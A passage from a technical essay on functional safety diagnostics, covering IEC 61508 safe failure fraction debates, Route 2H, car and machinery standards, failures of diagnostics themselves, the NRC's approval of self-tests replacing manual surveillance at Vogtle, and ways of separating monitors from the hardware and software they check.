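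There is still a case for giving some credit to safe failures. If a designer changes the output circuit so that a burnt-out transistor closes the valve instead of holding it open, a dangerous failure becomes a safe one and the trip is safer. SFF rises, as it should. But because SFF is a ratio, a designer can raise it by a similar amount by adding new safe failures and leaving the dangerous ones in place.

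### The dispute over reliable parts

A ratio also doesn't reflect how often the equipment fails. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* compares two designs. One uses expensive, reliable components and no diagnostics, and has 50 dangerous failures per billion hours. The other uses cheap components and has 5,000, but its diagnostics catch 99% of them. Both have 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, which is in the SIL 3 range for equipment that has to act often.

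The cheap design meets the 99% SFF threshold for a single SIL 3 channel. If all the reliable design's failures are dangerous, its SFF is 0 and it doesn't qualify for any SIL as a single type B channel. Its designer would have to add diagnostics or redundancy, which would complicate a design that is already reliable enough.

The post's author put a similar choice to engineers on LinkedIn, and the 58 votes split evenly. Ten voters belonged to the IEC working group responsible for the standard, and seven of them preferred the reliable design with an SFF of 0. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that the people who maintain the standard disagree about the principle.

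Analog Devices argues that the usual objection, that nobody should rely too heavily on a predicted failure rate, applies equally to the cheap design, whose prediction may be just as wrong. If both designs fail ten times as often as predicted, each will have 500 undetected failures per billion hours. The cheap design also depends on its coverage figure. If its true coverage is 98% instead of 99%, its undetected failures double to 100 per billion hours, even at the predicted failure rate. Errors of this size are plausible, since McGough and Swern's avionics self-test fell more than eight percentage points short of its target on gate faults.

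A better argument for diagnostics is that they may catch failures the analyst never listed. Some of the poll's voters seem to have expected the design with diagnostics to do better in practice because its tests would also reveal some design faults. Suppose each design has another 100 unforeseen dangerous failures per billion hours. The reliable design would detect none of them, bringing its undetected total to 150. If the other design's tests caught half, its undetected total would be 100. The choice therefore depends on how much of the real risk the failure analysis misses, and on whether the tests are general enough to detect those failures. The analysis probably covers most of the risk for a simple relay, but may not for a processor running complex software. This supports stricter treatment of type B elements, provided that the tests can detect such faults.

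Analog Devices raises another problem with averaging. A chip can have a high SFF because its most frequent faults are easy to detect, even if nothing checks for the rarer ones. Suppose a chip's memory has 1,000 failures per billion hours, mostly bits flipped by radiation, and an error-correcting code brings the memory's SFF to 99.9%, leaving one undetected failure per billion hours. The rest of the chip could have 110 dangerous failures per billion hours with no diagnostics at all, and the whole chip's SFF would still be 90%.

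How far this can go depends on what the analyst includes in one element, because the 2010 edition applies the limits to each element. In *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), the certification company exida argued that an element should contain all the equipment needed to perform a safety function. It also defined the failure categories itself because it found the standard's definitions unclear. An assessor comparing two SFF figures should therefore check where each supplier drew the element's boundary.

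Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) had reached a firmer view by the time of *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*. They concluded that architectural limits may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but that SFF should not determine them and is "an unnecessary concept". IEC has still kept SFF. The contents list of the third-edition draft, IEC (2025), includes separate tables of maximum SIL for type A and type B elements and an annex on calculating SFF.

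### Route 2H

The 2010 edition offers an alternative for equipment with a long record of use. It calls the method based on SFF Route 1H and the alternative Route 2H. Analog Devices describes Route 2H as one outcome of a debate about SFF in the IEC committee around 2008. It sets a minimum HFT for each SIL without using SFF, and it has only minimal requirements for diagnostics. The last column of this table shows what a type B element would need under Route 1H with the same redundancy:

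| SIL | Minimum HFT under Route 2H | SFF needed under Route 1H at that HFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2, low demand | 0 | 90% |
| 2, high demand or continuous | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% |

In Lundteigen's example, the transmitter's SFF of 85% made a second transmitter necessary, but Route 2H would allow a single one. Route 2H could also raise the example controller with 60% coverage from SIL 1 to SIL 2 in low-demand use. With 90% coverage, the controller would gain nothing, because Route 2H also requires a second channel for SIL 3.

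In exchange, the engineer needs field data on failure rates from similar equipment in similar conditions, and the calculation must allow for uncertainty in those rates. exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016) puts the required confidence at 90%. There is no agreed rule for how much operating experience is enough. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years.

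Even with that much data, the example controller's failure rate would remain quite uncertain. At 60 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, the plants should find about two in 30 million hours. If they found exactly two, the upper limit of the rate at 90% confidence would be about 177 per billion hours, nearly three times the original estimate. PFDavg would rise to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. That is still well within what Route 2H allows for a single channel, but the engineer would have to use the higher figure in the total for the whole function.

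exida's *Criteria for the Application of IEC 61508:2010 Route 2H* argues that this route gives a realistic SIL and avoids "artificial redundancy". The company certifies devices by this route using its own failure databases, so it has a commercial interest in the method. Analog Devices considers the route unsuitable for new electronic modules, which have no field record, and its redundancy requirements impractical for robots, where space, weight and cost matter. Lundteigen adds that a hardware or software upgrade can make the earlier data invalid. Route 2H therefore helps most with valves and other equipment that changes slowly, and least with the complex electronics for which designers rely most on self-tests.

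### Cars and machinery

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, uses a single-point fault metric, which is the share of the safety-related hardware's failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that can defeat the safety function on their own and that no safety mechanism covers. The example controller has 60 such failures out of 1,000, so it would score 94%, the same as its SFF. Redundancy raises this score, because a fault that a second channel can cover is no longer a single-point fault, whereas in the IEC table a second channel moves the design to another column. A separate latent fault metric deals with faults that stay hidden and become dangerous only when another fault occurs.

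Analog Devices reports that the car metrics in ISO 26262 use thresholds similar to those in IEC 61508. The only reason it knows of for these thresholds is that ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508. The similarity may help with reuse. Gofore (2025) expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to lead eventually to guidance on architectural limits for car components used in other machines, such as laser sensors on mobile machinery.

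For machinery, ISO 13849 uses average diagnostic coverage, which weights each part's coverage by its rate of dangerous failure. The example controller's average would be 90%. The standard combines this average with the parts' reliability, the type of architecture and protection against common-cause failure to give a performance level from a to e. Its coverage bands start at 60%, 90% and 99%, the same as IEC's.

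Average coverage avoids one flaw of SFF, because a designer cannot raise average coverage by adding safe failures. ISO 13849 also gives some credit for reliability alone. A single channel built from well-tried, highly reliable components can reach level c, one level below the equivalent of SIL 2, with no diagnostics. Analog Devices still considers average coverage a worse measure than SFF, because it gives a designer no credit for turning dangerous failures into safe ones. If half of the controller's 600 dangerous failures per billion hours became safe and the tests still caught 90% of the rest, its undetected dangerous failures would fall from 60 to 30 per billion hours, but its average coverage would stay at 90%.

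## Speed, response and failures of the diagnostic itself

Diagnostic coverage doesn't account for how quickly tests detect a failure or whether anyone acts on the detection. The example controller's tests detect 540 of its 600 dangerous failures per billion hours, so its coverage is 90% whether each detection takes a second or a week. IEC 61508 therefore gives credit for a test only if it runs often enough and leads to a definite response. A designer also has to consider what happens if the diagnostic stops working and nobody notices.

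### How fast a test must be

The diagnostic test interval is the time between successive tests for the same fault. If a memory cell sticks just after the test has read it, the fault stays hidden for a full interval. The controller then needs time to react and close the valve.

The process safety time is the time between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the event itself, if the safety function does not act. For a single channel in high-demand or continuous mode, the 2010 edition gives credit for a test if:

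test interval + reaction time < process safety time

A test that meets this condition protects the vessel even if the pressure starts to rise at the very moment the controller fails.

Suppose a version of the pressure trip protects a small vessel that a pump refills all day. The pump overshoots about ten times a day, and each time the vessel would burst 10 seconds later if the valve stayed open. The valve takes 3 seconds to close. The controller tests its processor, output circuit, clock and power supply every 2 seconds, so it can close the valve within 5 seconds of a fault in any of them. But it tests its memory in small pieces between other tasks and takes a minute to finish. The valve could therefore close as late as 63 seconds after a memory fault, so the memory test earns no credit under this condition.

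Memory faults account for 198 of the controller's 540 detected failures. If they no longer count as detected, its coverage falls from 90% to 57% and its SFF from 94% to 74%, which lowers the limit for a single channel from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Running the memory test every 6 seconds would bring the total to 9 seconds and restore the SIL 2 limit.

In high-demand mode, the designer can instead show that the test runs at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act. With ten demands a day, that means 1,000 tests a day, or one every 86 seconds, so the memory test qualifies because it runs every minute. A demand could still arrive before the test finds a fault. The test finds a memory fault after 30 seconds on average, and the chance of a demand in that time is about 0.35%. This adds only 0.7 failures per billion hours to the 60 that the tests miss.

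The factor of 100 is less adequate when coverage is very high. At exactly 100 tests per demand, a demand would arrive before the next test for about 0.5% of detectable failures. For the controller with 99% coverage, that is 3 failures per billion hours, half as many as its tests miss. The alternative is also unavailable in continuous mode, where the function is always in use, leaving no gap between demands for the test to run in.

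ISO 13849 uses the same factor of 100 for a single machine channel with separate test equipment. This factor can be hard to meet on a press. If a hand enters every 20 seconds, the test has to run every 0.2 seconds.

The interval between diagnostic tests depends largely on the type of test. Analog Devices' *Are Some Diagnostics Self-checking?* compares two uses of a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short code that the sender computes from a block of data and the receiver recomputes. On a communication link, the receiver checks every message as it arrives, which is fast enough even for continuous mode. A CRC over a whole flash memory takes much longer because the controller must read all of it, so it may be too slow for some applications.

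For low-demand functions and for redundant channels, the 2010 edition instead requires the test interval plus the repair time to be less than the mean time to restoration used in the PFDavg calculation. The calculation for the original pressure trip uses eight hours, so an hourly test leaves technicians seven hours for the repair. A daily test would not qualify, but the engineer could recalculate with a restoration time of 32 hours, which would raise the controller's PFDavg by only about 5%.

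### What must happen after detection

The response that the 2010 edition requires depends on the redundancy and on how often the function acts:

| Arrangement | Required response to a dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| Single channel, high demand or continuous | Bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there |
| Single channel, low demand | The same, or repair the fault within the assumed time while other measures give equivalent protection |
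| Redundant channels | The same, or isolate the faulty part and keep operating while technicians repair it within the assumed time |

If a repair takes longer than the calculation assumed, the equipment must go to a safe state.

"Equivalent protection" means protection at least as good as the safety system provides when it has no faults. For a SIL 2 trip, the temporary measure would have to fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. An operator watching a pressure gauge is unlikely to achieve that, especially over a 30-day wait for a spare part, so a plant without a better substitute has to shut down.

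Isolating a faulty part also takes care, because it can remove redundancy. The larger version of the pressure trip has three transmitters, and any two high readings close the valve. Suppose the controller detects that one transmitter is faulty. It can keep the plant running in two ways. If it counts the faulty transmitter as a vote to close, one more high reading closes the valve, so the trip can still tolerate another dangerous failure. If it ignores the faulty transmitter but still waits for two high readings, both remaining transmitters have to work.

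An alarm does not put a system in a safe state by itself, so it earns credit only as part of a response that someone can complete in time. In the small-vessel example, an operator would have less than 10 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and close the valve. Operators in the process industry often have longer, and IEC 61511 requires proof tests of any alarm that alerts them to a dangerous fault in the safety system.

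### When the diagnostic fails silently

A diagnostic can fail safely. If the circuit that monitors the processor burns out and cuts power to the valve, the plant shuts down and technicians find the cause. But the circuit may instead get stuck signalling "no fault". The pressure trip still works, so nothing looks wrong. If the processor hangs a year later, nothing cuts the power and the valve stays open.

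The order of the two failures matters. If the processor hangs first, the diagnostic is still working and closes the valve. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* represents this with a model of three states: everything works, the diagnostic has failed silently, or the safety function has failed without detection. Here are the rates for the example controller at 99% coverage, assuming that its diagnostic circuits fail silently 100 times per billion hours:

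| From | To | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Function failed, undetected | 6 |
| Everything works | Diagnostic failed silently | 100 |
| Diagnostic failed silently | Function failed, undetected | 600 |

Losing the diagnostic makes undetected dangerous failures a hundred times as frequent, because all 600 dangerous failures go undetected instead of 6. At 90% coverage the increase would be tenfold, and at 60% it would be two and a half times. The increase is therefore larger for designs that rely more on their diagnostics.

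The effect on the calculated risk depends on how long the diagnostic can stay broken. Suppose the yearly proof test only checks that the valve closes on a false high reading. This shows that the trip works but not that the diagnostic does, so a broken diagnostic could go unnoticed for the plant's whole life. Over 20 years, the diagnostic would be out of action for 0.9% of the time on average. During that time the controller behaves as if it had no self-tests, which would raise the contribution of undetected failures to PFDavg from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the yearly test also covered the diagnostic, for example by inserting a fault and checking that the valve closes, the contribution would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

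An analyst can easily overlook failures of the diagnostic itself. Analog Devices points out that under the 2010 definition, these are not dangerous failures of the safety function, because the function still works. An FMEDA can therefore follow the definition correctly and leave them out of the total.

### What the standards require of the diagnostic

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has surprisingly little on failures of the diagnostic itself. According to Analog Devices, the supplier has to state the diagnostic's failure modes and failure rate in the safety manual, the document that tells users how to apply a component safely. It is unclear what the user should do with them. Part 2 sets no minimum for how many of the diagnostic's own failures must be detected. Annex D of Part 6, which is mainly about common-cause failures, includes guidance that the diagnostics' integrity should match the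 target SIL, but Part 6 is not binding.

The standards for cars and machinery are more specific.

| Standard | What it requires or assumes |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | A latent-fault metric of at least 60%, 80% or 90% for ASIL B, C or D |
| ISO 13849 (machinery) | Test equipment with a mean time to dangerous failure of more than half the tested channel's |
| IEC 62061 (machinery) | The same systematic capability and PFH as the safety function, or a test of the diagnostics every two years |

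The latent-fault metric starts with the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware, including the diagnostics, and subtracts the failures that can defeat the safety function on their own. The metric is the share of the remainder that does not stay hidden:

Latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults / rate of all faults that cannot defeat the function on their own)

This metric helps expose hidden faults, but it has the same weakness as SFF, because a large number of other failures can dilute the dangerous ones. The controller at 99% coverage has 1,000 failures per billion hours, and its diagnostic circuits have another 100. Subtracting the 6 undetected dangerous failures leaves 1,094. Even if nothing ever checks the diagnostic and all 100 of its failures stay hidden, the metric is 1 − 100/1,094, or about 91%, which meets the target for ASIL D, the highest level.

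The ISO 13849 condition is an assumption behind the standard's simplified calculation for a single channel with test equipment. It allows the test equipment to fail up to twice as often as the channel. Analog Devices gives the limit as half the channel's failure rate, which is four times as strict, so an engineer should check the standard's wording before relying on either figure. Either way, the engineer has to calculate the test equipment's failure rate unless it is obviously low enough.

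IEC 62061 treats a diagnostic as a function in its own right. According to Analog Devices, the 2021 edition offers the designer two options. The first is to give the diagnostic the same hourly failure rate and systematic capability as the safety function. Systematic capability grades how well a component's development guards against systematic failures, on a scale that corresponds to the SILs. The second option, which assumes a proof-test interval of ten years, is to have the diagnostic tested every two years. Testing every two years instead of every ten cuts the average time a silent failure lasts to a fifth. The newest edition keeps a clause on the realization of diagnostic functions.

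### The new clause in the third edition

IEC placed the new requirements on diagnostic functions in clause 7.4.12 of its 2025 draft of Part 2. Analog Devices describes two new requirements in the draft but doesn't give clause numbers. Diagnostics need a systematic capability and their own safe failure fraction (SFF), which the company calls DSFF. The highest DSFF the draft requires is 60% or 90%, depending on the case. For example, a single SIL 3 channel needs an SFF of 99% and a DSFF of 90%. The final wording may differ, since IEC registered the final text more than a year after it circulated this draft.

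Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's account of the new edition, expresses the hope that the edition will settle the frequent arguments in assessments about "diagnostics of diagnostics". The edition could at least keep them from continuing indefinitely. In the 20-year example, silent failures of the diagnostic added 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to PFDavg. If nine tenths of those failures caused a shutdown instead, the rest would add only a tenth as much, and a third layer of checks would bring little further benefit.

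Some diagnostics may meet the requirement without additional checks. Analog Devices gives the example of the CRC on a communication link. If the circuit that computes a 16-bit code breaks, it has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the right code by accident, and any wrong code trips the system. The circuit that compares the codes is the weak point because it can stick at "don't trip". The company assumes the computing circuit is ten times as large as the comparison circuit and calculates a DSFF above 99%. That figure requires most of the comparison circuit's failures to be safe, but even if all of them were dangerous, the DSFF would be about 91%, still enough for SIL 3.

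In another of the company's examples, detecting the fault depends more on how the plant operates. A converter measures a controller's output current and reports whether the current is correct. If the converter sticks at one value, the fault shows up as soon as the output changes. But if the output stays the same for a year, the converter could stick at the expected value and miss a later fault in the output. A trip that seldom acts may keep its output constant in this way. One remedy is to switch the converter to a different test voltage from time to time and see whether its reading changes.

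A watchdog timer is harder to justify this way. The processor has to reset the watchdog before its time runs out, and as long as it does, a failed watchdog looks the same as a working one. The only way to tell them apart is to deliberately let the timer run out.

### The 10⁻⁵ per hour rule

A plant's ordinary control system, such as the one that runs the pump, can also cause hazards when it fails. A designer who can show that it rarely fails dangerously needs less protection from the trip. Part 1 limits this claim so that designers can't use it to easily avoid the standard's requirements. If a designer claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour (about one in 11 years), the control system becomes safety-related and has to meet them.

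The limit is the upper end of the failure-rate range for SIL 1 in high-demand mode. Claiming one dangerous failure in 50 years would mean claiming SIL 1 performance, so the designer would have to do the work that SIL 1 requires. Even a claimed failure rate above the limit needs support from data or experience. The rule applies to control systems using any technology, so it would also cover an AI agent that controlled equipment.

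Analog Devices suggests that the same rule could make a diagnostic safety-related, and that a designer might avoid this by claiming a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for it. If the designer then used that rate in the calculation, a diagnostic that failed silently and was checked yearly would be not working about 4% of the time. The controller with 99% coverage would then average about 31 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours instead of 6, as if its coverage were 95%.

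### Replacing manual tests in US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how far reactor operators may rely on self-diagnostics in protection systems, which shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling. The technical specifications in a reactor's licence require manual surveillance tests of this equipment at set intervals. These tests take a lot of work, and newer digital systems already check many of the same things continuously.

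The NRC's *Guidance on Self-Test and Surveillance Test Provisions* (Branch Technical Position 7-17, 2016) sets out what the agency's reviewers should look for. Self-tests and surveillance tests should together find all detectable failures. If an operator wants credit for automatic tests in place of manual ones, staff must be able to confirm that the automatic tests are running, and to test and calibrate the test equipment. Anything the automatic tests do not cover should still be tested manually. The plant also needs an automatic or procedural way to compensate for a failed component.

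The NRC also recognises that a self-test can make a system worse by adding software and circuits that can fail. The improvement in detection should therefore outweigh the additional failures. The test equipment should have the same safety classification as the system it tests, unless it is independent enough that no failure of the test can block the safety function.

Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, became the first major case. Their protection system has four separate divisions and uses Common Q, a digital platform from the reactor supplier Westinghouse. In March 2019, while both reactors were still under construction, the operator applied to remove four kinds of manual test. Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System Surveillance Requirement* (2019) lists them:

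| Manual test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Channel check | Whether channels that measure the same quantity agree |
| Channel operational test | Whether a signal injected near the sensor produces the right alarms and trips at the right limits |
| Actuation logic test | Whether the logic gives the right output for different combinations of inputs |
| Actuation logic output test | Whether the command gets from the logic to the modules that control valves and other equipment |

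The company also wanted to change how it showed that the digital equipment responds fast enough.

The NRC issued the amendment on 22 November 2019. Southern Nuclear says the change replaces "select manual tests and inspections" with automatic diagnostics, and calls it a first-of-a-kind precedent for the industry. The company expects less work for technicians and fewer human errors during testing.

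Most of the manual tests that remained in the company's proposed text cover equipment at the two ends of the system. Technicians would still send a real or simulated signal through the interface modules every 24 months and check that certain isolation valves move to the correct position. They would also check that valves in the reactor's water make-up lines close within 30 seconds, and continue to calibrate the neutron detectors against instruments inside the reactor core. No self-test in the electronics can show that a valve will move. Valves also account for most of the risk in the 61508 Association's example.

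Southern Nuclear reasoned that software does not wear out, so testing it means checking that the code has not changed and that it is running. These checks would detect a corrupted program but not a mistake that was in the program from the start, which repeating the same manual test every few months would probably miss too.

#### The evidence

In March 2020, Westinghouse submitted a general method that other plants with Common Q could use. The NRC's draft evaluation, in Westinghouse's *Comments on Draft Safety Evaluation for WCAP-18461* (2020), explains the reasoning and describes part of the Vogtle review. For Vogtle, NRC staff had examined the development and testing of the diagnostics, the operating history of other Common Q systems, and how Westinghouse controlled changes to the platform. The history of other systems mattered because Vogtle had none of its own. Two other US plants had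 used the platform since 2003.

In the general method, the engineer lists the components that a manual test covers, identifies how each can fail, matches each failure to a diagnostic, and judges whether the diagnostic finds it and leads to an adequate response. The engineer can drop the manual test only if the diagnostics find every fault the test would have found. The diagnostics must also run predictably, raise an alarm for every fault they detect, and meet the same quality requirements as the rest of the system.

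The IEC's diagnostic coverage is the share of all dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, whereas the NRC staff compared the diagnostics with the manual test they would replace. A fault that neither the diagnostics nor the manual test could find would lower the IEC figure but would not count against removing the test. But under the NRC's comparison, good coverage of common faults can't make up for missing a rare one, as it can in a single percentage.

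The draft applies the comparison to each kind of test. NRC staff accepted automatic comparison between channels in place of channel checks. They also accepted diagnostics in place of operational and logic tests, but only for components where the FMEDA shows coverage. For other components, the plant has to keep the manual test or create a new one. The draft is less clear about logic output tests. The staff did not evaluate their removal because Westinghouse had not proposed it, but the conclusion still lists them among the tests that plants could do without.

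A plant may use a fixed allowance for the response time of its digital equipment instead of measuring it. The staff accepted this because the electronics' response time normally stays the same unless something fails. Plants still have to measure the response times of sensors, valves and circuit breakers.

Even with the method approved, each plant has to do its own analysis before it can remove a test. It has to compare its failure analysis with Westinghouse's, look for failures that Westinghouse did not list, and assess any diagnostics specific to the plant. Westinghouse's *NRC approves elimination of surveillance testing for Common Q Platform* announces that utilities can now "fully eliminate surveillance testing". Under the conditions in the draft, that can apply at most to the digital platform, and only after each plant has completed this analysis.

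#### Checks on the diagnostics

The draft also deals with silent failures. Some functions in Common Q exist only to monitor the diagnostics, and they set off an alarm in the control room if one fails. One of the platform's watchdogs must receive a signal within a set time window, so it reacts if the processor signals too early or too late. The watchdog can raise an alarm, trip its division or set the outputs to a predefined state, depending on how the plant has configured it.

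NRC staff did not consider automatic monitoring sufficient, because the monitoring functions can themselves fail undetected. They required people to look for faults as well, for example through operators' rounds and monthly reports by a system engineer. If a diagnostic failure disables one division, the other three can still shut down the reactor. Westinghouse also designed the platform to give the safety functions priority over the diagnostics, so a long self-test should not delay a shutdown.

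The platform's history shows why these checks are necessary. *Experience from Simplified Safety Evaluation Report Common Q Platform Pilot Project* (Stattel, 2019), an NRC engineer's presentation, describes a problem that Westinghouse discovered during testing and reported to the NRC in 2017. One of the platform's watchdog timers, which should detect a stalled processor, was not active. Westinghouse's earlier description of the watchdog functions was also inaccurate.

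The NRC concluded that the systems already in use could still perform their functions. But its 2013 approval of the platform rested partly on incorrect information, and it asked Westinghouse for a corrected report, which arrived in 2019. The original reviewers had assessed a diagnostic that was documented but not running in the equipment. A failure rate for the timer's components would not have predicted this, because the timer had not worn out.

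## Separating the check from what it checks

A diagnostic can be fast, well tested and in working order, and still give no protection against a fault that also disables it. Suppose a pressure trip's processor and its watchdog are separate circuits, but a sag in the supply voltage freezes both at once while power still holds the valve open.

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines dependence in terms of probability. Failures A and B are dependent if:

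P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the processor is out of action 0.1% of the time and the watchdog 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be out of action 0.001% of the time. If one in ten processor failures also disables the watchdog, that rises to about 0.011%, eleven times as much.

Most designers can't measure that joint probability because double failures are too rare, so they have to argue for independence. They list everything the check shares with the thing it checks, such as memory, processor time, clock, power supply and specification. For each item, they either remove the sharing or show that a fault in it leads to a safe state. Part 6 of the standard quantifies the remaining dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures that also affect the others.

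### Software that shares a computer

The trip's controller might also run a display and keep a log. The logging code could write one value past the end of its list and overwrite the pressure limit, or it could spend several seconds compressing a file while the trip waits for the processor. In either case, the vessel loses its protection even though the trip's own code contains no mistake.

Part 3 calls the property that rules this out non-interference. One program must not be able to change another's data in memory, and it must not be able to delay another by starving it of the processor or locking something it needs. Memory-protection hardware can block the stray write. A fixed schedule can guarantee the trip processor time, provided that someone has worked out the longest time each task can take. The operating system can also cut off a task that overruns.

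These techniques are in Annex F, which IEC (2010) labels informative, meaning it is guidance. The 2025 IEC draft keeps that status. The obligation is in the main text of Part 3. When software for functions of different SILs shares a computer, all of it must meet the highest SIL present unless the designer shows independence in both memory and time, or shows that any breach of independence is under control. Software with no safety role also counts as safety-related unless the designer shows one of these. If the trip has 5,000 lines of code at SIL 2 and the display and log have 45,000, a designer who can't show separation has to develop all 50,000 lines to SIL 2.

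The operating system that enforces the separation has to meet the highest level too, because a mistake in it could remove every barrier at once. Besides memory and processor time, tasks can share a watchdog, power, sensors and communication links, according to a Brown University lecture on systems that mix safety levels. If the display task resets a shared watchdog, for example, the trip task can stop running without the watchdog timing out.

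The weak point is the quality of the analysis. In the mailing-list discussion *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) agreed that the standard requires an analysis to establish non-interference, but asked how anyone establishes that the analysis "is done well". Part 3 gives no coverage figure for separation like the one for a memory test, so the assessor has to judge the argument.

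Separation is harder to argue for when the monitored component uses machine learning. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, most of them working on cars or telecommunications. Four described the learned model as a black box whose inner states they could not see, sometimes because the supplier would not disclose them. Companies often base the safety claim on a conventional monitor instead, which a functional safety manager said requires safe communication and memory protection between the monitor and the model. Nobody can inspect a black box to show that it will never write to the monitor's memory, so something outside the model has to prevent it. Another interviewee suggested running the monitor on a separate device next to the main one, partly because cars have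 little computing power to spare.

### From a self-test to a separate processor

Designers can separate a check from its subject to different degrees. This table compares four common designs on four faults in the pressure trip:

| Fault | Self-test in the same program | Watchdog with its own clock | Two cores in lockstep | Separate monitoring processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A register bit sticks in one core | Detects it if a test pattern exposes it | Detects it only if it upsets the timing | Detects it once it changes an output | Detects it if it spoils something the monitor checks |
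| A software mistake hangs the program | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it, because both cores hang | Detects it |
| The processor's clock drops to half speed | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it, because both cores slow down | Detects it if the monitor has its own clock |
| An engineer enters a limit of 16 bar instead of 10 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if someone worked out the monitor's limit separately |

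A self-test in the same program shares almost everything with the code it protects. It can still find worn hardware, but only if enough of the processor still works to run the test and act on the result. A program stuck in a loop never reaches the test, and memory corruption can overwrite the variable that stores the result. McGough and Swern's avionics self-test partly avoided this problem because hardware outside the processor would read its final count.

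A watchdog needs its own clock because a timer that shares the processor's clock slows down with it. Suppose a program sends a pulse every 10 milliseconds and the watchdog accepts pulses 8 to 12 milliseconds apart. If the processor runs at half speed, the pulse arrives after 20 milliseconds and the watchdog trips. It also trips at double speed, when the pulse arrives after 5 milliseconds, but a watchdog with only an upper limit would accept that pulse. The ISO 26262 ratings in Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* match IEC's coverage limits for watchdogs with and without a time window.

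A wrong calculation delivered on time satisfies either type, as does a pulse from the wrong part of the program. If a timer interrupt sends the pulses, they can continue long after the main task has stopped. Analog Devices describes a stronger version, in which the watchdog chip regularly checks for a particular bit pattern from the processor. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are now leading designers towards watchdogs that operate independently of the protected device and check the timing of individual tasks.

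In lockstep, two identical cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle, as *FlexStep* (2025) explains. The pair appears to software as a single core. This catches a random fault in either core as soon as it changes an output, without test patterns. But identical cores in the same state can make identical errors, which the comparison can't detect. *SafeLS* (2023) therefore calls for diversity as well as duplication, so that a shared disturbance produces different errors. A common method is to run one core a few cycles behind the other. A voltage dip then hits them at different points in the program and is more likely to produce different results. The delay doesn't help detect software mistakes, because both cores run the same faulty code.

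Lockstep also takes up a second core for every task, including those that don't need checking. *FlexStep* proposes saving snapshots of the main core's registers, so that another core can rerun the stretch of program between two snapshots and check it. The designer can then choose which tasks to check, but an error may go unnoticed for longer than one cycle.

#### A separate monitor

German carmakers adopted a three-level concept for electronic throttles that combines several of these ideas. Level 1 is the ordinary engine control, which turns the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle opening. Level 2 runs on the same processor but separately calculates how much torque the pedal position permits and compares this with the torque the engine is producing. Level 3 includes a separate monitoring chip that keeps sending questions to the main processor. The processor can answer correctly only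 if its self-tests pass and the level 2 steps have run in the right order. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip can cut power to the throttle motor without the processor's help. The main processor also checks the chip by occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose and seeing whether the chip counts it.

Suppliers sell chips for this role. Dataweek, an electronics magazine, describes one that sends queries to a main processor within set time windows and checks the processor's clock and voltages, while the processor monitors the chip's power supply.

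The monitor can be much simpler than the processor it supervises. Microchip's *System Design Approach* explains that the monitor has until the end of the process safety time to react, so it can average readings or use other slow methods. The small vessel would burst after 10 seconds and its valve takes 3 seconds to close, so the monitor would have up to 7 seconds, during which the output may be wrong. Two equal processors that must both agree to keep the output on would react almost at once, but they would require a second full-sized processor.

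A separate monitor doesn't help if it relies on the same wrong information as the main processor. If both read one pressure transmitter and it sticks at 8 bar, both get the same wrong reading. The monitor also can't be relied on if it takes its pressure reading from the main processor, or if its shutdown command has to pass through that processor.

### Two channels on one chip

Manufacturers have long wanted to put both channels of a redundant design on one chip. Two copies of a circuit on the same chip are the closest hardware counterpart to an AI model checking its own work, because the copies have the same design and depend on the same surroundings.

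The rules are in Annex E of Part 2, which was new in the 2010 edition. IFA, a German institute for occupational safety, describes their origin in *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012). IFA consulted the semiconductor industry, and a group of experts drew up measures for custom-made chips. Germany proposed these to IEC while IFA and others tried them out in approvals of real devices. After long discussions, the committee extended them to integrated circuits in general, though the annex covers only digital ones.

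IFA lists the main measures. Each has a physical reason:

| Measure | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| A separate block of silicon for each channel, with a minimum distance between blocks | Short circuits and interference between channels |
| Measures against power supply faults, such as a dedicated supply for each block | A supply fault that disables both |
| Symmetrical supply wiring, and connections between blocks that do not cross | Unequal disturbance, or one fault that reaches both blocks |
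| At least 60% diagnostic coverage in each channel, including a response to heating from chip defects | A defect in one block that overheats the other |

The coverage requirement means that a designer who uses duplication still needs self-tests. The requirement is only a minimum. Two copies of the example controller at 60% coverage would still qualify only for SIL 2 under the architectural limits.

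#### The on-chip score

The designer also has to estimate β_IC, the beta factor for two channels on one chip. The calculation starts from a basic value, usually given as 33%, then adds points for features that tie the channels together and subtracts points for measures that separate them. The result must not exceed 25%, according to Analog Devices and the Hitachi engineer Kanekawa. A claim should use the starting value and the points for each measure from the annex itself.

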